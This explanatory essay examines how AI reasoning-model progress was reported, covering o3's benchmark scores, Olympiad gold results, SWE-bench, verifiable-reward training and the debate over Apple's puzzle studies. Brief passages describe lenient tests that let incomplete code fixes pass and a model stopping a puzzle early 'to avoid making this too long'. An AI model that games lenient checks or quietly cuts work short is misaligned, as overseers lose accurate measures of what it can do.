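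Even a sound score would have been hard to interpret. In *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* (March 2025), a former silver medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad who had been alarmed by the 25% recounts that Glazer was shocked too, and expected o3 to win an easy gold medal at the Olympiad. By March the public could try o3-mini, which OpenAI credited with 32% on FrontierMath when it used a programming tool. The medallist knew of no recent Olympiad problem that it could solve, and it did worse on school competition problems than he had at about fifteen. He attributed this to FrontierMath accepting only answers that a program can check, such as a number or a matrix. Such problems often reward knowledge and careful calculation, while Olympiad problems ask for proofs.

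Glazer partly disagreed. He had read the chains of thought from o3-mini's high-scoring run and found that they were extremely long and that the model often caught its own mistakes and backtracked until it reached an answer. These chains of thought support Bengio's view of inference scaling better than the score does, because they show how the extra compute helped. Their length also means that the medallist, who used the ordinary chat version, tested the model with much less thinking time than OpenAI had given it.

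Epoch AI later held a competition for human teams on a small part of FrontierMath. *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that the average team solved 19% of the problems and OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22%, but the teams together solved 35%. Bengio's "many (but not all)" comparison with human experts fits this result well, though the result is for a newer model than o3 and he was writing about several tests at once.

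### The o3 that OpenAI released

The o3 that OpenAI released to the public in April 2025 was a different model from the preview in the chart. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists the differences that OpenAI confirmed. The public o3 could work with images and was adjusted for chat and other products. OpenAI hadn't trained it directly on ARC-AGI, although its training data probably included some of the public puzzles from the internet. OpenAI also did not offer users as much computing power as the preview had used.

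ARC Prize tested the public version of o3 at three settings. On the semi-private puzzles, it scored 41% at the low setting and 53% at medium. The medium run returned answers for 93 of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize counted the rest as wrong. At the high setting, o3 answered 37 puzzles and got 82% of those right, but the first answers to come back were mostly for easier puzzles, so ARC Prize left this score off its leaderboard.

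| Test | o1 | o3 preview, December 2024 | o3 as released, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI | 32% | 75.7% and 87.5% | 41% and 53% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | – | – | 1.9% and 2.9% |
| FrontierMath | – | Over 25% | About 10% |
| GPQA Diamond | 78.0% | 87.7% | 83.3% |

Where the table gives two scores, the model used more computing power for the second. The released model's GPQA score comes from Beebom, and the o1 score next to it is the one from the vote.

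ARC Prize had run the preview on its own unpublished puzzles and stood by the scores, so the lower scores in the retest don't mean the December results were false. The retest shows that people couldn't buy that performance in April, but not why, because the model, its training and its computing power had all changed together. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* sensibly concluded that results from unpublished models call for caution.

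The retest also gives some reason to doubt that more thinking brings better answers. Answers that took longer were more often wrong, presumably in large part because harder puzzles take longer. But on puzzles that o3 solved at both the medium and high settings, the high setting used more tokens to reach the same answer, so the extra compute was wasted on these easy puzzles.

### R1 and the cost of reasoning

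R1 is the only evidence in the note that reasoning could become cheaper. One reason R1 is cheap to run is its "mixture of experts" design, which the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes in its commentary on the report. The model has many specialised parts and uses only a fraction of its more than 600 billion weights for each token. Each token therefore needs less calculation, and this reduction adds up over a long chain of thought.

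*U.K.'s International AI Safety Report Highlights Rapid AI Progress* (Jackson, 2025) cites a comparison from *Nature* in which an experiment that cost more than $370 with o1 cost less than $10 with R1. Prices include the seller's margin, so this doesn't mean that R1 needed only a thirty-seventh of the computing. More importantly, the comparison is with o1, so it shows only that a developer could offer roughly the performance of September 2024 for much less. Bengio had no evidence that anyone could do the same for o3.

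Three months later there was some evidence that costs could come down. OpenAI (2025) announced that the released o3 performed better than o1 at the same cost and speed, and expected it to be smarter and cheaper than o1 for most real uses. On ARC-AGI-2 it cost $1.22 a puzzle at the low setting and $2.52 at the medium one, a striking drop given that the preview had cost $26 a puzzle on easier ones. But OpenAI achieved part of the drop by giving the model less computing power, and the scores fell too. Bengio was right that costs could come down, but the performance that had impressed him in December was not yet available at the lower price.

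### Which of the claims held up

The claims about test scores depended most on the preview. A weaker version of them holds for the released o3, which at the medium setting was the strongest public model that ARC Prize had tested and scored 53%, well above o1's 32%. But no model that people could use in the first half of 2025 had as large a lead as Bengio's chart showed. It is hard to say whether he would have considered 53% a breakthrough. That score is far higher than most experts expected of a general-purpose model a year earlier, but also close to what simple programs could have achieved.

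Bengio carefully described the evidence as early test results from an unreleased model and separated scores from real-world ability. But he could have told policymakers, in a sentence each, that the most striking scores came from expensive runs and that OpenAI had paid for one of the tests, FrontierMath. On the day o3 was announced, ARC Prize reported that the model had been trained on public puzzles and disclosed the 172-fold difference in compute. The FrontierMath dispute was in the news in January, when he was evidently still working on the note, since it mentions R1.

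Bengio was more cautious than he needed to be about whether inference scaling improves performance. The two ARC-AGI runs show directly that more computing power raised the same model's score, and OpenAI reported in April that o3's performance kept climbing when it could think for longer. But he was not cautious enough in presenting the o3 results as a whole as a sign of what inference scaling can do, because much of o3's lead over o1 probably came from additional training. A policymaker could easily conclude from the note that anyone with enough money could get such results from an existing model.

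The chair was right to leave open the question of o3's real-world ability. The first evidence came when OpenAI released the model and reported that outside experts had found 20% fewer major errors in its work than in o1's on difficult real-world tasks, with the biggest improvements in areas such as programming and consulting. That gain is useful but much less dramatic than the jump on ARC-AGI, and the figure comes from the company that sells the model.

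Bengio committed himself to very little by forecasting that progress may stay fast or accelerate, because "may" also allowed for a slowdown. Progress has still gone the way he suggested. In April 2025 the released version of o3 scored less than 3% on ARC-AGI-2. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had nearly solved the next version, ARC-AGI-3, which has a completely different format from the original. Fortune (2026) reports that ARC Prize measured 99.9% in its own test, with a particularly powerful setup. Some of the habits of December 2024 remained, however. OpenAI gave the score as 98.6% in its draft announcement and 99.99% in the published one, and some of the scores it listed for other models changed more than once within a day.

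### How the press reported the note

The chair's note takes up two of the report's roughly 300 pages but got a large share of the attention. Research Money's *AI systems are getting better as autonomous AI agents pursuing a goal* (2025), a Canadian report, stayed close to Bengio's wording and quoted his admission about the reasoning test. Jackson, writing for TechRepublic, opened with that test and mentioned that there was no indication yet of how well o3 performs real-world tasks. Bengio had written that the results "suggest" inference scaling may help, but Jackson wrote that they "confirm" that more computing power will improve performance. Her article also presents o3 as one of the systems the 96 experts had assessed, although they finished their text before OpenAI announced the model.

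The firm Gilbert + Tobin went further, telling its readers that OpenAI had already released o3 and that early tests suggested inference scaling could take AI past a barrier at the level of human performance. It had understood the main report to mean that progress after 2030 would need fundamental breakthroughs nobody had yet made. Bengio's remarks about o3 and R1 led it to wonder whether those breakthroughs had arrived early.

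## What progress in mathematics and coding did the October 2025 update report?

The first Key Update appeared on 15 October 2025, almost nine months after the first edition and less than four months before the second (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *First key update*, 2025). That day, the chair, Bengio, and the two lead writers, Clare and Prunkl, explained the early release in an opinion article, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. They wrote that reasoning models were a recent development with uncertain implications in January, but by October had become "background infrastructure", everyday tools that millions of people used. Developers now trained every major general-purpose model with reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning.

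The three writers worry that people get used to new AI abilities so quickly that it is hard to keep an accurate sense of how fast AI is improving. An ability that would have startled people a year earlier now gets only a brief mention in a product update. A policymaker reading the January edition that autumn would have found o1 presented as the newest reasoning model, except in two pages on o3 and R1.

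### The explanation for the gains

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report First Key Update*, credit most of the progress to inference-time enhancements and to training that teaches models to reason step by step, "rather than simply training larger models". The January report had wavered over whether o1's long chain of thought came from training or from software around an unchanged model. The update largely settles on training. Reinforcement learning comes first in its account and extra computing power per answer second, and the best models typically use both. (The glossary still lists chain of thought among the techniques that leave the underlying model unchanged.)

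The body of the update makes a weaker claim than its introduction. It attributes the gains "in significant part" to the two methods and says that pre-training remains important. The four largest training runs known at the time all produced models released in 2025. Better pre-training methods and model designs had also let models process longer documents and conversations.

Developers were building larger models and adding reinforcement learning in the same year, so a higher score could come from either. To separate the two effects, someone would have to test one base model before and after reinforcement learning, or give the same post-training to a large model and a small one. The update doesn't describe such a comparison, name the four models, or show whether they had the best scores.

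The explanation is still plausible. Progress on GPQA Diamond had sped up sharply with o1-preview, to 21 points in four months. The January report estimated that the largest training runs grow fourfold a year. At that rate, they would be only about 1.6 times as large after four months, which seems too little to account for the jump.

In their article, Bengio and colleagues go further than the update. They say the improvements came largely without larger training runs, and infer that clever techniques remain to be discovered and that AI is more likely to keep improving than to plateau. The success of one technique is weak evidence that another will succeed, but it does show that progress had not depended on the size of training runs alone, so slower growth in training runs wouldn't necessarily stop progress.

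### Gold-medal scores at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest for the best school-age mathematicians. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours each to solve six problems worth seven points apiece. They must write out proofs, whereas AIME requires only a whole number as the answer to each problem.

In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems. The table compares these models with the systems Google DeepMind tried on the 2024 problems.

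| | Google DeepMind, 2024 | Google DeepMind, 2025 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | An advanced version of Gemini Deep Think | An experimental model |
| Problems solved | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Points out of 42 | 28 | 35 | 35 |
| Time | Two to three days | Within the contest's limit | Two sessions of 4.5 hours |
| Formal proof software | Yes | No | No |

Different people graded the two results from 2025. Google DeepMind entered officially, and the Olympiad's coordinators marked its proofs by the criteria they use for students, as Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. The Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, said the graders found the solutions clear, precise and mostly easy to follow. The coordinators checked the proofs but not the model or how Google ran it, so the only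 evidence that it kept to the time limit is the company's statement.

OpenAI didn't enter. It ran its own test on the same problems and announced the result on 19 July, two days before Google, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). According to OpenAI's announcement, which Willison quotes, the model worked from the official wording of the problems, without internet access or tools. Three former Olympiad medallists marked each proof independently and had to agree on the final score. OpenAI also posted the proofs online so other mathematicians could look for errors.

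The lowest score that earned a gold medal was 35 points. According to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*, 26 of the 630 students scored higher, five of them with perfect scores. Both models earned their 35 points by solving five problems worth seven points each, so they got no points for the one they failed.

The 2025 models solved only one more problem than the 2024 systems, whose score was already near the top of the silver range, but the method changed much more. In 2024, experts had to translate the problems into formal languages such as Lean, in which software can check every step of a proof, and then translate the proofs back. The systems used that year, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, were also specialised. The 2025 models read the problems and wrote the proofs in ordinary language, and finished in hours, which is why the result belongs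 in a report on general-purpose AI.

It is less clear how general the models were. OpenAI credits advances in "general-purpose reinforcement learning and test-time compute scaling" and denies using a narrow method built for the task. Google prepared its model more specifically for Olympiad problems. Luong and Lockhart write that the model received additional reinforcement learning on data that included theorem-proving, could consult a curated collection of good solutions, and had general tips on Olympiad problems in its instructions. Students may also prepare with old solutions and tips, but they can't consult them during the exam.

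The time limit also restricts a machine less than a person. Gemini Deep Think explores several possible solutions at the same time and combines them before it answers. Parallel work adds little to the waiting time, as the larger of o3's two ARC-AGI runs showed, so a model that keeps to the limit may still use a very large amount of computing power. Luong and Lockhart don't say how much Deep Think used.

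Bengio and colleagues summarize all this in one sentence about "competition-like conditions". In the highlights, they write that the best models "now solve" Olympiad questions at gold-medal level. They don't mention that one company had chosen its own graders, or that the public couldn't yet use either model. Google planned to give a version of its model to selected testers, including mathematicians, before offering it to paying subscribers. In the note on o3, the chair had at least stated that the scores came from an unreleased model.

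Later results support this one. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that in July 2026, models from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu scored full marks on that year's problems, as did only seven of the 666 students. An investor who gave the same problems to four other leading models reported that each scored the full 42 points.

### From 41% to over 60% on software problems

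The main evidence on coding comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems, each taken from a real request or bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the scoring. The model receives the text of the request or report and the project's code as it was before a human programmer resolved the problem, and has to change the code to resolve it. The changed code then goes through two sets of tests that the model hasn't seen. One set fails on the old code and should pass if the fix works, while the other already passes on the old code and checks that the fix hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

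Bengio and colleagues report that the best models solved almost none of these 500 problems at the start of 2024, about 41% late that year and over 60% by mid-2025. They took the figures from Epoch AI. "Over 60%" was probably low, since OpenAI puts the best score around August 2025 at 74.9%. The gap may come from differences in scaffolding, the software around a model, which developers can tune for their own models before they announce a score.

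Bengio and colleagues also looked at how programmers used these tools. In a 2025 Stack Overflow survey, 51% of professional developers used AI tools daily, but 47% said they somewhat or highly mistrusted them. In experiments at several large companies, programmers with AI code completion finished 26% more tasks, and the less experienced gained most. But in a smaller experiment, 16 experienced developers took 19% longer when they used AI. They were working on large projects they already knew well, and Bengio and colleagues suggest it may have been quicker for them to make changes directly than to work through an assistant.

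Neither the company experiments nor the smaller experiment is a good test of the progress on SWE-bench Verified. The company experiments, published in 2024, concern tools that suggest the next lines of code, while on SWE-bench a model has to find and fix a fault by itself. The smaller experiment used AI from early 2025, before much of the rise to 60%.

The best score on SWE-bench Verified was 95.5% by June 2026, according to a comparison by R&D World (2026). However, OpenAI had stopped reporting scores on the test in February because of faulty marking and signs that models had been trained on the solutions. Harder tests have replaced it. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) describes 100 tasks chosen because they were difficult for leading models. The best model scored 67.3% on them in November 2026.

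### Expert questions beyond mathematics and code

Humanity's Last Exam covers more than 100 subjects, so it gives some idea of whether the gains reached beyond mathematics and programming. Bengio and colleagues report that the best models answered about 26% of the questions correctly as of August 2025, while models from early 2024 had answered less than 5%. In their article, they give roughly the same rise, from about 5% to about 25%, but start it at the beginning of 2025. The rise therefore took about a year and a half by the first account and about nine and a half months by the second, and both can be right only if scores barely moved during 2024.

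The exam's answer key also has errors. Bengio and colleagues list among the known shortcomings of such tests a check by the research organisation FutureHouse that found about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. A model with perfect knowledge of those subjects would therefore lose marks. The best score had still reached 65.0% by September 2026, achieved by a model with access to tools, according to Digital Pakistan.

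The article also gives scores on two tests that are useful for judging the o3 announcement of December 2024. The best score on FrontierMath rose from about 10% at the beginning of 2025 to about 25% in October, and the best score on GPQA Diamond rose from about 75% in December 2024 to 85%. But OpenAI had announced scores of just over 25% and 87.7% for the o3 preview before 2025 began. By OpenAI's figures, then, the best score had not improved on either test in more than nine months. Bengio and colleagues evidently left the preview's scores out of their baseline, which is sensible if the aim is to track models that people can use. As a result, part of the progress they report is public models catching up with results that OpenAI had already shown. GPQA Diamond has since become too easy to separate the leading models, and Artificial Analysis (2026), which ranks AI models, dropped it from its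 main index in September 2026.

### Why checkable answers make training easier

In their article, Bengio and colleagues describe the progress as most striking where answers are easy to verify. Mathematics and programming qualify because a program can check a final number or run tests on code.

One advantage of marking answers with a program is that it saves time and money. If a developer wants a model to attempt each of 100,000 problems 16 times, there are 1.6 million attempts to mark. At ten minutes each, human experts would need about 267,000 hours, more than 130 years of full-time work for one person, and they would have to start again once the model improved. A program can do the marking in a small fraction of the time, for little more than the price of the electricity.

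An automatic check is also harder to influence with style, which has no effect on a program that compares two numbers. When people compare two answers, they may prefer the one that sounds more confident or reads better, so a model that learns from their choices can improve its style without getting more questions right.

The supply of problems matters as well. In its common form, this training learns from the contrast between good and bad attempts at the same problem. If all the attempts succeed or all of them fail, there is nothing to compare. When each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that a group of *n* attempts contains at least one success and at least one failure is

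$$1-p^n-(1-p)^n.$$

If a model makes 16 attempts at a problem with a 5% success rate, the chance of at least one success is about 56%. With a success rate of 0.1%, that chance falls to 1.6%, and nearly all the computing power goes into attempts from which the model learns nothing. Developers therefore need problems that are hard for the current model but that it can sometimes solve, and they need harder ones as it improves. Mathematics has exercises at every level from primary school to research. Programming has public archives of bugs that people have already fixed, often with tests attached.

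Proofs are harder to mark automatically. An Olympiad problem often has no final number to compare, and simple software can mark a proof only if it is written in a formal language such as Lean. Luong and Lockhart mention theorem-proving data in Gemini's training but don't explain how proofs were graded during training. The Olympiad scores could mean that skills learned on problems with checkable answers carry over to proofs, or that developers had found a way to grade proofs automatically. The first would be more important, because it would suggest that training on mathematics and code can improve work that no program can mark.

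Even in programming, automatic checking is only as reliable as the tests. OpenAI examined 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4%), or 16% of the whole benchmark. One problem involves changing a tool that draws diagrams of computer code. Its hidden tests require a new function called "get_annotation", but the request never mentions that name, so a correct solution that used a different name would fail.

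Tests can also be too lenient. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a later audit of the successor test, SWE-Bench Pro. The human reviewers' most common complaint, raised about 9.4% of the tasks, was that the tests covered too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix could pass. Developers who train models on similar tests face the same difficulty, because they penalize good work if the tests are too strict and reward bad work if the tests are too lenient.

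Most tests also don't measure qualities that matter to the people who maintain the code. Bengio and colleagues cite one study in which AI-written code ran at least three times slower than human solutions and used far more memory, and another in which it was often more complex and harder to maintain. The speed study dates from 2024, and its first version came out before o1, so it can't show that reinforcement learning caused the problem. But training that rewards only passing tests doesn't encourage fast or readable code.

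Checkable subjects may not have pulled as far ahead as the scores suggest. Researchers prefer to build benchmarks that a program can mark, for the same reasons that developers prefer to train on such problems, so progress in other subjects is less likely to be measured. Bengio and colleagues contrast the high scores with simulated office work, where the best AI agents completed fewer than 40% of customer-service tasks and 30% of 175 tasks at an imaginary software firm. But those tasks differ from exam questions in many other ways, such as the number of steps and the need to deal with other people. More direct evidence of a gap comes from OpenAI's human raters, who preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o in mathematics and coding but not in some writing tasks.

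### Why the update singles out mathematics

Bengio and colleagues consider mathematical reasoning particularly important to monitor because they expect it to help with other work, such as verifying safety-critical software, solving complex scientific problems and conducting AI research.

Mathematical proofs can also be used to check software. Ordinary testing tries a program on a selection of inputs, so software that controls a train's brakes could pass thousands of tests and still fail on a combination of speed and signal that nobody tried. Formal verification instead states the requirement as a theorem, for example that the brakes always engage when the train passes a red signal, and proves that the program satisfies it for every possible input. Such proofs tend to be long and tedious, and few people can write them, so most software is not formally verified.

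A model that can write formal proofs could make this much cheaper. The model wouldn't have to be reliable, because the proof-checking software rejects any proof with a faulty step. People would still have to make sure that the theorem expresses what they want the brakes to do. By November 2026 models could handle very long proofs of this kind. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that they had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

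AI research depends on mathematics too. Training a model takes an enormous number of calculations, and a better algorithm can get the same result with fewer. Bengio and colleagues mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, as an example of researchers already using AI to improve algorithms. If a model helps make training cheaper or more effective, its developer can build a better model, which may then find further improvements. This possible feedback is a good reason to watch progress in mathematics more closely than progress in abilities such as writing poetry.

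The update's sources for all this are a survey of reasoning models and a position paper on formal mathematics, which give reasons to expect such benefits but don't measure them. Bengio and colleagues also point out that mathematics benchmarks use problems with clear answers and established solution methods, whereas working mathematicians often have incomplete information and several valid ways to proceed. In October 2025 that was a fair reason not to infer research ability from Olympiad scores, although AI proved major open conjectures within about a year.

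## Do higher scores show that the models reason?

In the October 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues report a debate about whether reasoning models do more than write out steps before they answer, and they leave the question open. Some researchers suspect that the higher scores come from sophisticated pattern-matching, in which a model recognises a familiar kind of problem and reproduces the usual steps.

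People can easily confuse whether the process behind a model's answers is reasoning, whether it is reliable, and whether it is useful. A pocket calculator is reliable and useful, but few people would say it reasons. Mathematicians do reason, and they still make mistakes when they are tired.

### Apple's puzzle experiments

The update's main evidence for pattern-matching is a study in which reasoning models failed above a certain level of complexity, even with computing power to spare. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a team of six at Apple, used puzzles for this study because they could make a puzzle harder in small steps while keeping the rules the same. A program could also check every move, including the moves that a model tried out in its chain of thought. There were four puzzles:

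- Tower of Hanoi: move a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a stopover, one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.
- Checker Jumping: make *n* red and *n* blue checkers on a line swap sides, with one empty space to move through. This takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
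- River Crossing: take *n* actors and their *n* agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there.
- Blocks World: rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern, moving only the top block of a stack.

Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek's R1 with V3, an ordinary model built on the same base. Each model made 25 attempts at every puzzle size and could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On harder ones, the reasoning models did better. Every model's accuracy eventually fell to about zero as the puzzles grew, although this happened at larger sizes for the reasoning models.

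The reasoning models' chains of thought grew longer as the puzzles got harder, but near the point of collapse they became shorter again, even though most of the token allowance was unused. This effect was strongest in OpenAI's o3-mini. On easy puzzles, models often found the solution early and then went on to explore wrong ones. They often reached a wrong answer early on the hardest puzzles and did not correct it.

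In another experiment, the team included the solution method in the question, so the models only had to carry it out. They still failed at about the same puzzle size on both Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. This is probably the study's best evidence that the models have trouble following logical steps, because finding a method should be harder than applying one.

### Impossible puzzles and long answers

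Within days, Lawsen (2025) argued in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the collapse came mostly from the design of the experiments. (Lawsen credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing.) Lawsen correctly objected that Shojaee and colleagues had marked models down for failing River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, which have no solution when the boat holds three people. The team dropped these cases in a revised version but maintains that its conclusion holds, because most of the models already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 moves.

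Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of tokens. Each move takes about ten tokens, so the full solution fits within a 64,000-token limit with 12 disks but not with 13. However, most models failed before they reached nine disks, which needs only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged this and suggested that the models chose to stop early. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early may explain some failures, but it doesn't explain wrong moves partway through a solution. Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255.

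When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. Lawsen admits that he ran too few trials for firm statistics. The result is also weaker evidence than it seems, because programs for Tower of Hanoi are a standard exercise and the models have probably seen many in training. Still, it suggests that the models had the right method available and that their difficulty was in carrying it out hundreds of times without a mistake.

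Small slips add up quickly in this puzzle. If a model gets each move right with probability *q*, and can't correct its errors, its chance of completing *m* moves is

$$q^m.$$

Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the chance of success if the error rate per move is steady. R1 solved 18.2% of the puzzles with eight disks, and the square of 18.2% is about 3%. So a steady rate of about one wrong move in 150 would be enough to produce the collapse that Shojaee and colleagues saw in R1 at nine disks, without any sudden loss of reasoning ability. It doesn't explain why the chains of thought got shorter, though, or why the models failed so early in River Crossing.

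The Apple team tested a related idea by running R1 without randomness in its choice of words. R1 still collapsed, at eight disks instead of nine, and the team concluded that random sampling wasn't the main cause. But a model without randomness can still make mistakes. In Blocks World, the same change moved R1's point of collapse from 30 blocks to 4. A limit that one setting can move that far is hard to interpret as a fundamental barrier to reasoning.

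### What later tests found

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the two most disputed puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and restarted the model from the position it had reached, so that no single answer was long. It still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse. They began to struggle at four disks and often moved pieces back and forth legally without getting closer to the goal.

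On River Crossing, by contrast, once the researchers used only solvable cases, Gemini reliably solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four, which can take 200 moves. It also had little trouble with a boat for two, the size that the Apple team had used for three pairs. The hardest case was five pairs with a boat for three, which has very few valid solutions. Size was therefore a poor measure of difficulty, since repeating a simple pattern can solve some large puzzles, while nearly every move in some small ones leads to a dead end.

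The failures on Tower of Hanoi have proved harder to explain away. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, let a model make one move at a time through a software tool and see the resulting position before choosing the next. This neither prevented the collapse nor delayed it. As the puzzles grew, the model's moves differed more and more from both the best moves and random ones, which suggests that it was following a fixed pattern that was sometimes wrong. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the tests to nine puzzles and to newer models such as GPT-5 Pro, and attributes the sharp collapse on Tower of Hanoi to small errors that compound as each added disk doubles the length of the solution.

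Bengio and colleagues therefore summarize the evidence too broadly when they write that reasoning models "cannot solve problems above certain complexity levels". The evidence supports only the narrower claim that several models from 2025 lost track in certain long puzzles when they had to write out every move themselves. The update mentions neither Lawsen's objections nor the first retest, though both had appeared by October 2025.

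### The claim about rephrased questions

The update also reports that reasoning models' scores drop "by as much as 65%" when researchers rephrase the questions. It cites *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), a study mostly by the same Apple researchers. In that study, the 65% drop was neither in a reasoning model's score nor caused by rephrasing.

Mirzadeh and colleagues started from GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. They turned 100 of its questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. For another test, GSM-NoOp, they added a clause to questions that sounds relevant but doesn't change the answer. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday twice as many as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis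 and answered 185.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the 25 models.

| Model | Type | Original questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added | Drop from original, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | Small, ordinary | 83.7 | 80.7 | 18.0 | 65.7 |
| GPT-4o | Large, ordinary | 95.2 | 94.9 | 63.1 | 32.1 |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | 95.1 | 94.5 | 66.0 | 29.1 |
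| o1-preview | Reasoning | 94.9 | 92.7 | 77.4 | 17.5 |

The 65% figure is for Phi-3-mini, a small model without reasoning training. It is a drop of 65 percentage points, which is nearly four-fifths of the model's original score. The January 2025 edition used the same study more accurately. It gave the 17.5-point drop for o1-preview and attributed it to irrelevant sentences, although it also wrote "%" instead of "percentage points".

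With the right figures, the study gives much weaker support to the update's argument. Changing names and numbers, the closest the study comes to rephrasing, lowered o1-preview's score by about two points and o1-mini's by less than one. When the researchers made the questions harder by adding two relevant clauses, o1-preview still scored 94.0%, while Phi-3-mini fell to 37.5%. Adding an irrelevant clause lowered both reasoning models' scores substantially, but o1-preview's fell by little more than half as much as GPT-4o's. Some of the irrelevant clauses might mislead a careful person. One question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and it isn't absurd to think that the donation is supposed to matter.

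A less well-known experiment is better evidence of pattern-matching. *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics* (2024) uses problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short questions from psychology that each have a tempting wrong answer. Changing the numbers did not significantly affect o1-preview's accuracy. But when the researchers changed the mathematics of the problems and left the wording almost the same, it answered only 10.0% correctly. The model kept applying the method that fitted the original, presumably because it had seen these famous problems many times. This is strong evidence that the first prominent reasoning model relied on familiar wording in some cases, but we can infer little from it about models that came two years later.

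### Had the models seen the questions before?

A model may also do well because the test questions or their solutions were in its training data, which researchers call contamination. This is especially hard to avoid with SWE-bench Verified, since its problems come from public software projects. The update cites an analysis by Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, who found that word-for-word overlap between models' output and the text of these problems reached 35%, compared with 18% on similar coding tests. Some overlap is normal because programmers write many things the same way. The difference between the two figures suggests memorisation, but it can't be used to calculate how much contamination raised the models' scores.

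There are similar signs in mathematics. Shojaee and colleagues point out that models did worse on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, although people did better on the 2025 exam. The 2024 exam had been public for longer, so its solutions were more likely to be in the training data. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that, for 21 of 25 models, the score on the original GSM8K questions was on the high side of the range of scores on new versions of those questions. Other researchers argued that a different statistical test was more suitable, and Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the differences would not be significant under that test.

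New questions are a better check. LiveCodeBench Pro is a programming benchmark designed to keep contamination low. According to Bengio and colleagues, the best reasoning model solved 53% of its medium problems and none of the hard ones without external tools. They present this as a warning about benchmark scores, but the 53% is also evidence of reasoning, because a model that only remembered solutions would not solve half of a set of fresh, medium-difficulty problems. The failure on hard problems showed a real limit in mid-2025, but it didn't last long. That same year, a Google DeepMind system reached gold-medal level at the world finals of the leading university programming contest.

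The gold-medal scores at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad are even stronger evidence, because the problems were new and people checked the proofs, which rules out remembered answers and lucky guesses. The models may well have combined techniques they had seen before, but students do that too. Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a "novel" goal, and they stress novelty to exclude memorisation. By that definition, the best models of 2025 could reason at least some of the time, even if the written steps don't always reflect how a model reached its answer. The failures on puzzles and reworded problems show that they didn't do so consistently. Benchmark scores can't settle whether reasoning also requires understanding or consciousness, so anyone who thinks it does won't be persuaded by this evidence.

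### Easy questions that models still get wrong

The 2026 edition of the report calls AI capabilities "jagged", meaning a system can do very well on difficult tasks but fail at others that look much simpler. For example, the October update had already reported that leading models did much worse than people at recognising different views of the same object, and that they sometimes reached correct answers through faulty logic.

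In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured this unevenness in the models of late 2026. They wrote 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four close variants.

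The top five of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. With four tries, they could solve every family. But when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, they succeeded on only 85.8% of families on average. The gap was much wider for weaker models. One could solve nearly every family with repeated tries but was consistently right on less than a fifth. Such a model can answer the questions but often doesn't, which an ordinary benchmark score doesn't show.

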